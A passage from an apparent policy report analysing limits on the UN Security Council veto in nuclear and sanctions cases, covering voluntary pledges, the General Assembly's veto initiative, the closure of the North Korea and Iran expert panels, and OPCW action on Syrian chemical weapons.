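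Campaigners at the launch hoped the pledges would also put pressure on states that did not sign. Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch said they would "raise the cost of the shameless use of the veto", though he expected this to take time. The higher number of vetoes since 2015 is discouraging but doesn't prove him wrong, because there were also more wars and worse relations among the great powers. If the pledges did add pressure, it was not enough to prevent vetoes of the drafts on Syria or Gaza.

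A signatory could also have disputed whether the pledges covered many of these cases. In July 2022 and July 2023 Russia vetoed drafts on bringing aid into Syria across its borders. Those drafts could be read as action to end atrocities, or as ordinary humanitarian relief in a country where atrocities were taking place. Other vetoes are plainly outside the pledges. Newsroom America's *UK Condemns Russia's Veto of UN Western Sahara Resolution* (2026) reports one that Russia cast on 30 October 2026, on a resolution concerning a UN mission and a political settlement.

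### Does the law already limit the veto?

Article 27(3) of the Charter sets a binding limit on voting by every Council member. In decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), by which the Council encourages settlement through regional organisations, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". A permanent member that is a party to the dispute therefore cannot veto these decisions. It also cannot vote yes, so the draft needs nine votes from the other fourteen members.

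Governments followed the rule at first. Between 1946 and 1951, India complied four times, Britain three times and Egypt once. Compliance then became rare. Security Council Report cites a count by the legal scholar Enrico Milano, who found 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990. Argentina did comply in June 1960, when it cited the rule and declined to vote on its own complaint about Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina.

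Russia's conduct in Ukraine revived interest in the rule. In 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution rejecting the referendum it was planning in Crimea, although critics considered Russia a party to the dispute. In February 2025 it vetoed amendments to another resolution on Ukraine. At the Assembly debate that followed, Liechtenstein, speaking for a group of states, argued that Russia should have abstained, according to a United Nations meeting report. Luxembourg's representative complained that "the perpetrator acts as the judge in his own case".

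During the Assembly's 2025–26 session, several states circulated a draft resolution to encourage better compliance with Article 27(3), but Gaston reports that nobody formally submitted it. Adopting it would have put some pressure on the permanent members, but it would not have forced any of them to abstain, because the Assembly cannot give the Council orders. The Charter also does not say who decides whether a state is a party to a dispute or whether a draft falls under Chapter VI.

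Even strict compliance with the rule would do little for a nuclear referral. Binding sanctions come under Chapter VII, where the rule does not apply. Russia and China are also not obviously parties to a dispute between Iran and the IAEA. The United States is easier to describe as a party to a dispute with Iran, because it bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. In a Chapter VI vote on that dispute, the sponsors might lose the American vote under the rule, while Russia and China could still cast theirs.

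Some lawyers make a bolder argument, that international law already forbids certain vetoes in atrocity cases. Jennifer Trahan sets it out in a book, *Existing Legal Limits to Security Council Veto Power in the Face of Atrocity Crimes*, and John Heieck has argued a version based on genocide alone. The argument about genocide has three steps:

1. All five permanent members have joined the Genocide Convention, which obliges them to prevent genocide.
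2. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that this duty requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it.
3. A vote on the Council is one of those means, so a permanent member that vetoes a measure capable of preventing genocide may be breaking its obligation.

The veto is a power, not an obligation, so a permanent member that refrains from using it breaks no Charter duty. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over other treaty obligations, but here there may be no conflict for it to resolve. The prohibition of genocide is also a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can override, and Trahan argues that the veto is subject to such norms. Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles.

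The third step is the weakest. A permanent member can say that the draft would not have prevented the crimes, or that the member was working to prevent them by other means. No court has ruled that a veto was unlawful. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding, and even if the Court found a veto unlawful, the defeated draft would not necessarily become a resolution.

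The argument does not apply as well to nuclear weapons. No peremptory norm against proliferation has comparable acceptance, and the NPT does not oblige its parties to stop other states from breaking it. The treaty does forbid the nuclear-weapon states to assist others in making nuclear weapons, but it would be a stretch to count a vote against sanctions as assistance.

### A pledge for nuclear findings

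On 17 September 2026, four days before Britain signed the French-Mexican declaration, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts on Iran. Infobae's *Reino Unido se une a la resolución francomexicana para limitar el veto* (2026) mentions this among recent vetoes, but the declaration would not have covered it even if both countries had signed.

A nonproliferation pledge would be easier to apply than the atrocity pledges, which have no agreed way to establish that a case qualifies. The IAEA's Board makes a formal finding of noncompliance on a known date, and a permanent member could promise not to veto certain drafts while such a finding remained unresolved. Nobody would need to gather support from fifty states or wait for the Secretary-General's opinion.

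The finding would settle whether the pledge applied, but not whether applying it was fair. In a case like Iran's, the pledge would commit Russia and China to withhold their vetoes based on a decision they had opposed. A pledge could require a larger majority, such as two thirds of the Board, but then neither the 2025 finding on Iran nor the 2011 finding on Syria would have triggered it.

The drafters would also have to say which resolutions the pledge protected. "Credible" is too loose, for the same reasons Britain and France liked it. A list of measures would be clearer, such as a demand for inspectors' access, a ban on supplying nuclear equipment, and the renewal of a panel of experts. Excluding armed force would answer the objection about excessive drafts, and Russia and China have already accepted that limit in the sanctions resolutions on Iran. If the drafters wanted to cover missiles,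 the list would have to mention them. A pledge limited to safeguards breaches might not have applied to the American draft on North Korea in May 2022, because missile tests prompted it.

Vital interests are a bigger difficulty. France thought an exception for them was necessary even in cases of genocide, and nuclear cases affect the permanent members' security much more often than genocide does. China shares a border with North Korea, and Russia has a defence treaty with it. An exception for vital interests would release both from the pledge in the case where it mattered most, but without one they would have little reason to sign. The pledge could keep the exception but require, as the French draft of 2015 did, that a vetoing state explain itself publicly and offer a credible alternative. The Assembly already debates vetoes under its veto initiative of 2022, but it cannot make the vetoing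 state propose an alternative.

A pledge on nuclear findings would probably also attract less public pressure. The campaign to restrain the veto in cases of mass atrocity has visible victims and human rights organisations to speak for them, whereas a finding of noncompliance may concern uranium particles at a warehouse. Many of the 128 governments that signed the declaration might hesitate over a pledge that seemed to support sanctions by the nuclear-armed states against everyone else.

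An American group, the Genocide Prevention Task Force, proposed a different kind of restraint in 2008. The permanent members would agree informally that vetoes in atrocity cases should stop a resolution only if three of them voted no. No draft since 1989 has drawn three vetoes. Applied to nuclear cases, the rule would have saved the 2022 draft on North Korea and both expert panels. Russia and China would have an obvious reason to refuse, because they could no longer block a resolution by themselves, while the United States, Britain and France still could if they voted together.

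France and Britain would be the permanent members most likely to sign a nuclear pledge, but neither has used its veto since 1989. Collecting signatures from other states would not persuade the members that still use the veto to join, as the 128 supporters of the atrocity declaration have found. To get Russia and China to sign, the sponsors would need to offer them something they wanted, as with snapback in 2015.

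## Making a permanent member answer for its veto

A pledge restrains only the permanent members that sign and keep it. The veto initiative, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2022 as resolution 76/262, doesn't depend on a pledge. The Assembly holds a debate after each veto, where the state that cast it can explain itself to all 193 UN members. Four vetoes since the resolution have concerned weapons of mass destruction or the programmes behind them, and the Assembly has debated all four.

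### What the resolution requires

The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) is little more than a page long. Apart from a transitional paragraph, it has four operative clauses:

1. The Assembly's president "shall convene" a formal meeting within ten working days of a veto, to debate "the situation as to which the veto was cast". The exception is when the Assembly meets in an emergency special session on the same situation.
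2. The permanent member that cast the veto goes to the top of the list of speakers.
3. The Assembly invites the Security Council to send it a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate.
4. An item called "Use of the veto" stays on the Assembly's agenda, so supporters do not have to win a new mandate every year.

These clauses impose a duty only on the Assembly's president. The vetoing state may speak first but does not have to speak, and the Council may decline to send a report. Both have cooperated so far. In October 2026 the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, thanked the Council for its timely reports and the permanent members for taking part, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026).

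The resolution does not require the debate to produce any result, so nobody has to propose a draft and the Assembly does not have to vote. In resolution 79/327, the Assembly later asked its president to write a summary of each debate that includes "recommendations for action", but no government has to follow them.

A debate also requires an actual veto. A permanent member's no vote counts as a veto only if the draft had the nine votes it needed (Arrocha Olabuenaga, *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262*). On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, which triggered a debate. The United States then voted against Russia's rival draft, but its vote did not count as a veto because only three members had voted for the draft (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

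Threats of a veto do not trigger a debate either. Even if the initiative had existed in 2011, Russia and China would not have had to explain the Council's inaction on Syria's reactor, because nobody put a draft to the vote. The initiative also does not cover obstruction in the Council's committees. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, has called the consensus rule in these bodies a "disguised de facto veto". Russia and China used that rule for months to stop the Iran sanctions committee from working, and this did not trigger an Assembly meeting.

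### How the Assembly adopted it

Liechtenstein led the drafting, which began more than two years before the vote and stopped for a year during the pandemic. By February 2022 Liechtenstein was working with nine other states, including Mexico, Ireland, Qatar and Turkey. Arrocha Olabuenaga, a legal adviser at Mexico's UN mission, says two Russian vetoes made the group's work more urgent. The first, in December 2021, blocked a draft on climate change and security that 113 states had co-sponsored. The second blocked a draft on Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

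The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 April 2022, with 83 co-sponsors including France, Britain and the United States. Support was not unanimous. Brazil and the Philippines said they would have abstained in a recorded vote, and Belarus dissociated itself from the decision, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution*.

Russia objected that permanent members already explain their vetoes publicly in the Council, so repeating the explanation in the Assembly would add nothing. China expected "procedural confusion". Thailand and the Philippines disliked the automatic meeting because it took the decision to meet away from UN members. India considered it piecemeal to deal with the veto separately from the Council's membership. Iran, which would benefit from a Russian and Chinese veto four years later, joined the consensus and called for regulation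 of the veto, saying permanent members had used it arbitrarily since the UN began.

### Counting the debates

The most useful count is in the United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), a table that the UN's research university last updated on 30 August 2026. Two vetoes have followed since:

| Period or veto | Dates with a veto | Debates under the initiative | Taken up in an emergency special session |
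|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2022 to 7 April 2026 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Iran panel of experts, 17 September 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Sahara, 30 October 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 16 | 6 |

Five of the six vetoes that went to emergency special sessions were about Gaza, and one was about Ukraine. The table counts dates because a single meeting can produce several vetoes. Russia and China voted no together on five of the dates, and Russia vetoed two amendments on 24 February 2025.

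Official UN figures do not always match the university's table. The United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (2025), a summary of a debate late that year, gives 17 vetoes and 17 meetings since the initiative began. The table lists vetoes on 19 dates by then, but on two of them permanent members vetoed only amendments to drafts. The UN probably left those two out, although its summary has no breakdown. The table lists only 13 debates, so the 17 meetings must include emergency sessions.

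In late October 2026 Rahman put the total at 21 meetings. That equals the number of dates in the table plus the veto on Iran, so his figure apparently includes both the emergency sessions and the amendments. The lower figure of 16 is a better measure of how often the initiative itself has produced a debate.

### Four debates on weapons

The first debate under the initiative opened on 8 June 2022, after Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Seventy-nine delegations took part. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, blamed the "flip-flop" of American policy. He said North Korea had suspended its nuclear and long-range missile tests in 2018, and the United States had responded with more sanctions. He wanted a presidential statement instead of the American draft, and he promoted a Russian-Chinese draft to relieve hardship in North Korea. Russia's representative said her country's reasons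 were available to everyone and that new sanctions would harm civilians without making the region safer.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Holds Landmark Debate on Security Council’s Veto of Draft Text* records other governments' direct replies to these points. The European Union's ambassador said the vetoed draft would itself have widened the humanitarian exemptions, including for products to fight COVID-19. Japan's minister said the veto had stopped the Council from keeping its 2017 promise to respond to intercontinental missile launches. North Korea's ambassador claimed a right to self-defence and asked why the Council had never condemned American missile tests.

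The Assembly debate was fuller than a Council meeting usually allows, and it included North Korea and neighbours that were not then on the Council. But the Assembly adopted nothing on North Korea. It could have, since that same afternoon it adopted, by recorded vote, a resolution on people displaced from two regions of Georgia.

The second debate on North Korea took place on 11 April 2024, two weeks after Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts and 19 days before the panel's mandate expired. Russia had told the Council that the sanctions no longer fitted conditions on the peninsula and should be reviewed regularly. Speakers in the Assembly warned that the veto set a dangerous precedent and could have a "cascading effect" on other sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Amid Spectre of Nuclear Conflict in Korean Peninsula, Veto in Security Council*. They were right that another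 panel would be vetoed, but the dispute over snapback is enough to explain the later veto on Iran.

Several delegations asked the Assembly to consider action to retain the panel's functions after 30 April, according to a summary by the Assembly's president (United Nations, 2024). The Assembly has the power to create investigative bodies, but it passed no resolution and the panel closed.

Less than a month later the Assembly debated a Russian veto on weapons in space. The United States and Japan had drafted a resolution that included an obligation not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Thirteen Council members voted for it on 24 April 2024 and China abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, spoke at the debate on 6 May, and his mission published the speech as *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at UNGA meeting*. He said that some of the Assembly's veto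 meetings concerned vetoes a state had cast because a decision was unacceptable to its national interests, while others followed a "provocative initiative" meant only to make a permanent member look bad. He placed the American draft in the second group.

He also objected on legal grounds, according to the United Nations' *UN / Use of Veto Outer Space Weapons*. He argued that the draft would have used the Council to impose restrictions that were not in the Outer Space Treaty, without prior discussion among legal and technical experts. The 1967 treaty already bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, so this objection could apply only to whatever the draft added. Japan's ambassador replied that the veto cast serious doubt on Russia's commitment to the peaceful use of space.

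On 20 May Russia put its own draft to the Council, covering weapons of any kind in space. UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council* reports that seven members voted for it, seven voted against and Switzerland abstained. The American deputy ambassador, Robert Wood, called it an attempt to distract attention after "widespread condemnation" of Russia in the Assembly. If he was right, the debate had at least made Russia feel it needed to respond. But Wood was not a neutral judge, and Russia and China had been proposing a treaty against weapons in space since 2008.

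The debate on Iran took place on 1 October 2026, the last of the ten working days allowed. Eleven Council members had voted to renew the panel of experts, and two had abstained. Deputy Ambassador Sun Lei said China had voted no to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong". According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), he traced the dispute to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, the "maximum pressure" campaign that followed, and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations. The National reports that Nebenzya promised to keep opposing an "unlawful and reckless course" and called for negotiations on an equal footing.

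Neither argument is much of a reason to keep investigators from looking into arms shipments. China complained about American conduct, which a panel would not have excused. Russia's legal argument does bear on the panel, because a panel would have nothing to monitor if the sanctions never came back. The European Union's representative replied that no state should prevent the Council from functioning. The United States announced during the debate that it would seek a monitoring panel outside the Council. The Assembly's next step was for Rahman to send the Council a summary of the discussion.

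### Does explaining a veto make it more costly?

When the Assembly adopted the initiative, Sweden's delegate, speaking for the five Nordic countries, supported it as a way to discourage use of the veto. The idea is that a permanent member wants votes, contracts and goodwill from the other governments in the Assembly, so it will sometimes abstain to avoid the embarrassment of facing them after a veto.

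The number of vetoes gives this little support. Sweden's delegate counted 17 occasions in the previous five years when a veto had blocked the Council, or 3.4 a year. The 22 dates from May 2022 to October 2026 average almost five a year. In October 2026 Harish argued that the initiative had failed as a deterrent, and he cited a larger increase. News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes* reports that he counted 18 vetoes between April 2022 and 2024, against four in the two years before. But his second period is longer than the first if it runs to the end of 2024, and two years is a short baseline.

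Wars explain much of the increase. Nine of the 22 dates concern the war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. Excluding those, the rate falls to just under three a year, lower than before the initiative. This isn't a fair comparison either, because the earlier figure includes vetoes on the war in Syria. The frequency of vetoes depends too heavily on which wars are under way and which drafts governments put to the vote to show whether the debates deter anyone.

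The conduct of individual permanent members is a little more informative. The United States co-sponsored the initiative and told the Assembly in 2022 that the veto was not meant to give a state automatic protection from accountability. It then cast vetoes on eight of the 22 dates, all on Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN. The prospect of explaining itself did not stop it from using the veto to protect Israel.

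China is a more promising case. It joined Russia's vetoes on North Korea in 2022 and on Iran in 2026, but not the two in 2024 on the North Korea panel and on weapons in space. China may have wanted to avoid another appearance in the Assembly. It may also have objected less to those drafts, or seen no need to vote no when Russia was going to do so anyway. The votes don't show China's reasons, but an official's account of the decision could settle the question.

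Supporters reply that deterrence was never the main purpose. When Liechtenstein's ambassador, Christian Wenaweser, introduced the resolution in 2022, he argued that all UN members should have a voice when the Council cannot act, since it acts on their behalf. In November 2024, according to the United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*, Liechtenstein's delegate told the Assembly that the veto no longer ended the conversation. By this standard the initiative has worked. Debates take place on time, vetoing states attend, and governments without a Council seat can question them on the record about their reasons.

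This is a fair defence of Liechtenstein's position, but the Nordic governments publicly promised that a veto would have heavier consequences for the state casting it, so critics are entitled to ask for evidence. Some supporters are also dissatisfied with debate alone. At the meeting in late 2025, several speakers complained that the debates had achieved little tangible impact. A year earlier, Brazil had complained that many of the meetings amplified accusations.

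### What the Assembly could do after a debate

None of the debates in the university's table led the Assembly to adopt a resolution. Gaston examines the two from the 2025–26 session, one on an American veto of a Gaza ceasefire draft and the other on a Russian and Chinese veto of a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. In the second debate, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, encouraged members to propose draft resolutions. In its summary, her office suggested steps such as calling for restraint and using the UN Secretary-General as a mediator. Gaston points out that the Assembly has often adopted resolutions of this kind, and suggests that the Assembly's failure to adopt one this time was part of the "missed opportunity" that delegates had blamed on the Council.

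The Assembly has the authority to go further, because Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the UN Charter let it discuss and make recommendations on almost anything within the UN's scope. The Assembly and the Council have long worked on the same matters in parallel, and the International Court of Justice has accepted the practice, although Article 12 appears to stop the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute the Council is dealing with. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting, and no state can veto them.

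The Assembly could recommend sanctions itself. After the veto of May 2022, for example, it could have recommended that every state limit its oil sales to North Korea to the level in the American draft. In 1962 the Assembly asked UN members to break off diplomatic relations with South Africa and boycott its goods because of apartheid. Many governments ignored the request, and the Council did not impose a binding arms embargo until 1977.

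A recommendation is not binding, and it gives a government that follows it less legal protection than a Council decision would. The government cannot rely on Article 103 to override a trade agreement with the target, so the target might sue it. This matters more for oil or banking than for arms and sensitive nuclear equipment, which governments can usually refuse to export anyway.

The Assembly could also create an investigative body under Article 22 of the Charter, which lets it set up the subsidiary bodies it needs. In December 2016 it created one to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, after Russia and China had vetoed sending the war to the International Criminal Court. It could have set up a panel on North Korea the same way in April 2024, and it could still set up one on Iran. In *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston (2026) similarly argues that the Assembly can, on its own authority, preserve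 the monitoring work of the UN mission in Western Sahara after the veto that ended the mission.

An Assembly panel could collect shipping records, interview witnesses and publish what it found. It could not enter a country without that country's consent, and states would have no binding duty to give it information. It would also need money from the UN, which is short of cash. These limits matter less for sanctions monitoring, because much of the evidence comes from governments that want to share it. But many governments might hesitate to vote for a panel on Iran, since it would be monitoring sanctions that Russia and China say do not legally exist.

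The third possibility is Uniting for Peace, a procedure the Assembly adopted in 1950, during the Korean War. If a permanent member's veto keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours. Any nine Council members can call the session by a procedural vote, and so can a majority of UN members. The procedure is available even if a veto is only threatened, so the Assembly could use it in cases like Syria's reactor that the veto initiative doesn't cover.

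Emergency sessions have produced resolutions, but the veto debates have not. In its 2025–26 session, the Assembly adopted two such resolutions on Ukraine, one on the return of Ukrainian children and one renewing its call for an immediate ceasefire. The procedure's legal force probably has little to do with the difference, since Uniting for Peace gives the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter, as Gaston explains. Governments call an emergency session because they want a resolution and expect it to pass, whereas a veto debate takes place whether or not anyone has a proposal. None of the four vetoes on weapons led to an emergency session.

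The International Court of Justice set a limit on all these options in 1962. It held that the Assembly can do more than discuss and recommend, but must refer a matter to the Council if coercive action is necessary. The Assembly cannot order a state's assets frozen or inspectors sent into its laboratories.

The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a legal question behind a veto, as the Assembly's president suggested in November 2024. One such question is whether snapback restored the sanctions on Iran. In its 2024–25 session, the Assembly asked the Court about Israel's obligations towards UN agencies, and the Court answered in October 2025. An opinion on snapback would not bind Russia or China, and it might go against the Europeans. But a government deciding whether to freeze an Iranian company's assets could then rely on the Court's reasoning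 instead of having to choose between the permanent members' competing letters, as it does now.

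## Investigating and penalising a breach without the Council

Sanctions that the Council orders normally stay in force until it votes to end them, but the panels of experts that investigate breaches close after a fixed term, often a year, unless the Council votes to renew them. Any permanent member can veto either vote. In 2024, Russia could not lift the sanctions on North Korea by itself, but it used its veto to close the panel that reported who was breaking them. Russia and China later did the same to the panel on Iran. Governments that wanted either set of sanctions enforced had to investigate breaches some other way and find penalties that did not need a Council vote.

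### How the two panels ended

The Council created the North Korea panel in 2009. It had eight experts, including one from each permanent member, and reported twice a year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, while thirteen Council members voted for it and China abstained. Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador, accused the panel of repeating biased information and said it could no longer assess the sanctions objectively. Russia had also wanted the sanctions to expire unless the Council renewed them each year. This would have been the reverse of snapback, allowing Russia to end the sanctions with a single veto.

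Russia may have had a more direct motive. Kenyon (2026) points out in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, a critical commentary, that the panel's 600-page final report documented several Russian breaches. The panel also noted that Russia had stopped publishing trade data in April 2022, which made its dealings with North Korea harder to measure. Russia therefore had something to gain from the panel's closure, though this doesn't prove that it wanted to silence the panel.

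Snapback restored the Iran panel for one year in September 2025, but the panel never started work. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council failed all year to agree on the panel's members. On 17 September 2026, nine days before the mandate expired, the United States proposed extending it to September 2027. Eleven Council members voted for the draft, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

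Russia's main reason was that it considers snapback invalid. According to The Tribune's *Unilateralism serves no one's interests* (2026), Nebenzya said there were "no legal or procedural grounds" for the session and that the draft was meant to make the sanctions look legitimate. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the Council to promote negotiations and not give individual members a platform for confrontation. TASS's *Russia calls on the West at UN to halt dangerous actions* reports that after the vote Nebenzya also demanded that the UN Secretary-General and his staff "rectify the errors made". He presumably meant that they had treated the sanctions as being in force.

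The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that she described a wider campaign against sanctions monitoring, citing delays or refusals in appointing experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic. Her account of the motive for the veto is plausible, given the American allegations about Russian arms shipments to Iran. But a government that sincerely believed the sanctions had ended would also have voted against a panel to monitor them.

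The sanctions committee continued after the vote because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term and needed no renewal, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Britain told the General Assembly that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every UN member. According to the text of that statement, FCDO's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, panels monitor and report on evasion, recommend ways to make sanctions work better, and help the committees. The IAEA still reports on Iran's nuclear programme, but its inspectors do not trace arms shipments or look for frozen money.

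If a panel's mandate lasted as long as the sanctions, it would not need the renewal vote that closed these two. But its experts would still have to be appointed, and Russia and China kept the Iran panel empty for a year without casting a veto.

### A monitoring team of like-minded states

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the work of the closed North Korea panel. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The governments themselves gave the team its mandate to monitor and report breaches of the Council's sanctions on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Koreans working abroad in information technology.

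The third, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, although the Council had told all states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The workers earned North Korea between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, and the government took 80 to 90% of their wages. The team also reports that Russia brings workers in on student visas and that some of them make military drones in Tatarstan.

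The team estimates that there are 20,000 to 70,000 workers in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia. The two countries had nearly 80,000 between them before the ban, so the total may have halved or grown. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives "around 100,000", which is the top of the team's combined range.

The team uses information from its member governments and public sources. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify all the media reports it uses, but it has "high confidence" in its conclusions. Before publishing, it told 35 countries what it had learned about them, invited them to respond, and included replies that contained new and substantive information.

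The change took away little formal access, since the UN panel could not enter North Korea without permission either, and the Council had only "urged" states to give it information. But it did make it harder to get help from other governments. A government that would have answered a letter from the UN may ignore one from a group of American allies, and nearly all the workers are in China and Russia, which no longer have experts involved in the investigation.

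The loss of authority is clearer. The UN panel reported to a Council committee, and if all fifteen members agreed, the committee could add people and companies to a sanctions list that every UN state had to enforce. The MSMT's members can act on its reports only through their own sanctions, which they do to some extent. *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明 国連の監視役なき後のMSMT報告受け、米豪EUが指定* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU, Australia and the United States sanctioned people and organisations involved in overseas labour, cyber activity and unlawful cooperation with Russia. An Australian listing would have little effect on a Chinese factory that employs North Koreans and sells only in China.

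North Korea attacks the team as partisan. *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) reports that North Korean officials called the MSMT a "ghost group" backed by the United States and said that no third party may investigate the country's relations with others. On 31 October the foreign ministry said the Western governments lacked the "means and ability to prove the effectiveness of their sanctions", according to *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (The Korea Times, 2026). North Korea also rejects the Council's resolutions, so it would hardly have welcomed a report from the UN panel. The team's composition matters more to governments in Africa and Asia that have no strong view on North Korea and must decide whether to expel its workers. They have some reason for caution, because the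 team's members are unlikely to scrutinise one another's companies as closely as China's.

The team has a clear advantage over the UN panel because Russia and China cannot close it or hold up its reports. Its members still consider it second best, and in FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* they urged the Council to restore the UN panel to its former strength and structure.

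### The American proposal for Iran

Immediately after the Iran veto, the American delegation said it would stop trying to establish the panel and focus on getting the committee a chair and an updated sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency. The National reports that two weeks later, on 1 October, Ambassador Waltz told the Assembly that the United States was "advancing an independent, multilateral panel" on Iran. Other countries could join, but Waltz did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. France had said on the day of the veto that it would study how to ensure states enforced the sanctions. The Gulf News report mentions one possibility, a team modelled on the MSMT whose members would include Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

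The MSMT would be harder to copy in Iran's case. Russia and China voted for the sanctions on North Korea and do not deny that they exist, so a report that a Russian company has broken them amounts to an accusation that Russia is ignoring its own vote. Russia and China would answer that no such sanctions on Iran exist. The panel's organiser would also be a country that has bombed Iran twice since June 2025. The panel could still publish shipping records and photographs of weapons, which others could check and which depend less on trust in the panel. But a government that wanted to disregard the panel would have a better excuse than North Korea's trading partners have.

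### Chemical weapons in Syria

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention went further when a veto ended an investigation. The convention bans chemical weapons for all of them, including the five permanent members of the Council, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

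By then there were reports of new chlorine attacks. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether an attack had taken place but had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify the perpetrators. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. It blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks.

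The Council had said in 2013 that it would impose Chapter VII measures if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, on the basis of the team's first findings, nine members voted for them and Russia and China vetoed the draft. Russia then blocked the renewal of the team's mandate three times:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
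|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Renew for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew for a year, with changes | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend for 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Bolivia cast the only other vote against each time, and China abstained. The first veto came two days before the team published its finding on Khan Shaykhun, and Russia said the Council should read the report before deciding. Russia later objected that the investigators had not visited the town and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the attack was allegedly launched. Both statements were true and were reasonable grounds for criticising the work, but they were weaker grounds for closing the team, which could have continued investigating. Russia proposed keeping the team on condition that it redid the Khan Shaykhun case, but that draft won only four votes. The team closed on 17 November.

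Seven months later, Britain and its allies took the question to a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where every party has one vote and none has a veto. A decision on substance needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. The Conference has since taken three main decisions on Syria or because of it:

| Date | Decision | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
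| 27 June 2018 | Lets the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria | 82 | 24 |
| 21 April 2021 | Suspends Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 |
| 30 November 2023 | Recommends that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment | 69 | 10 |

Russia argued that the 2018 decision was unlawful because only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the Conference was changing the convention without following the amendment procedure. The second charge was serious because a single party can block an amendment by voting against it. Supporters replied that Article VIII already told the Conference to take "the necessary measures to ensure compliance", and that the OPCW could hardly do so without knowing who had broken the rules. The supporters' reading of the text is stronger, although the text doesn't mention identifying perpetrators. Russia also opposed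 the budget that paid for the new work, and lost that vote by 99 to 27 in November 2018.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team began work in 2019. Syria refused to deal with it, so the team relied on interviews, samples, munition fragments, satellite images and flight data. It names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. In its first report, in April 2020, it concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. Later reports held the air force responsible for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma that April, where 43 people died. They also held Islamic State responsible for a mustard gas attack on Marea in 2015.

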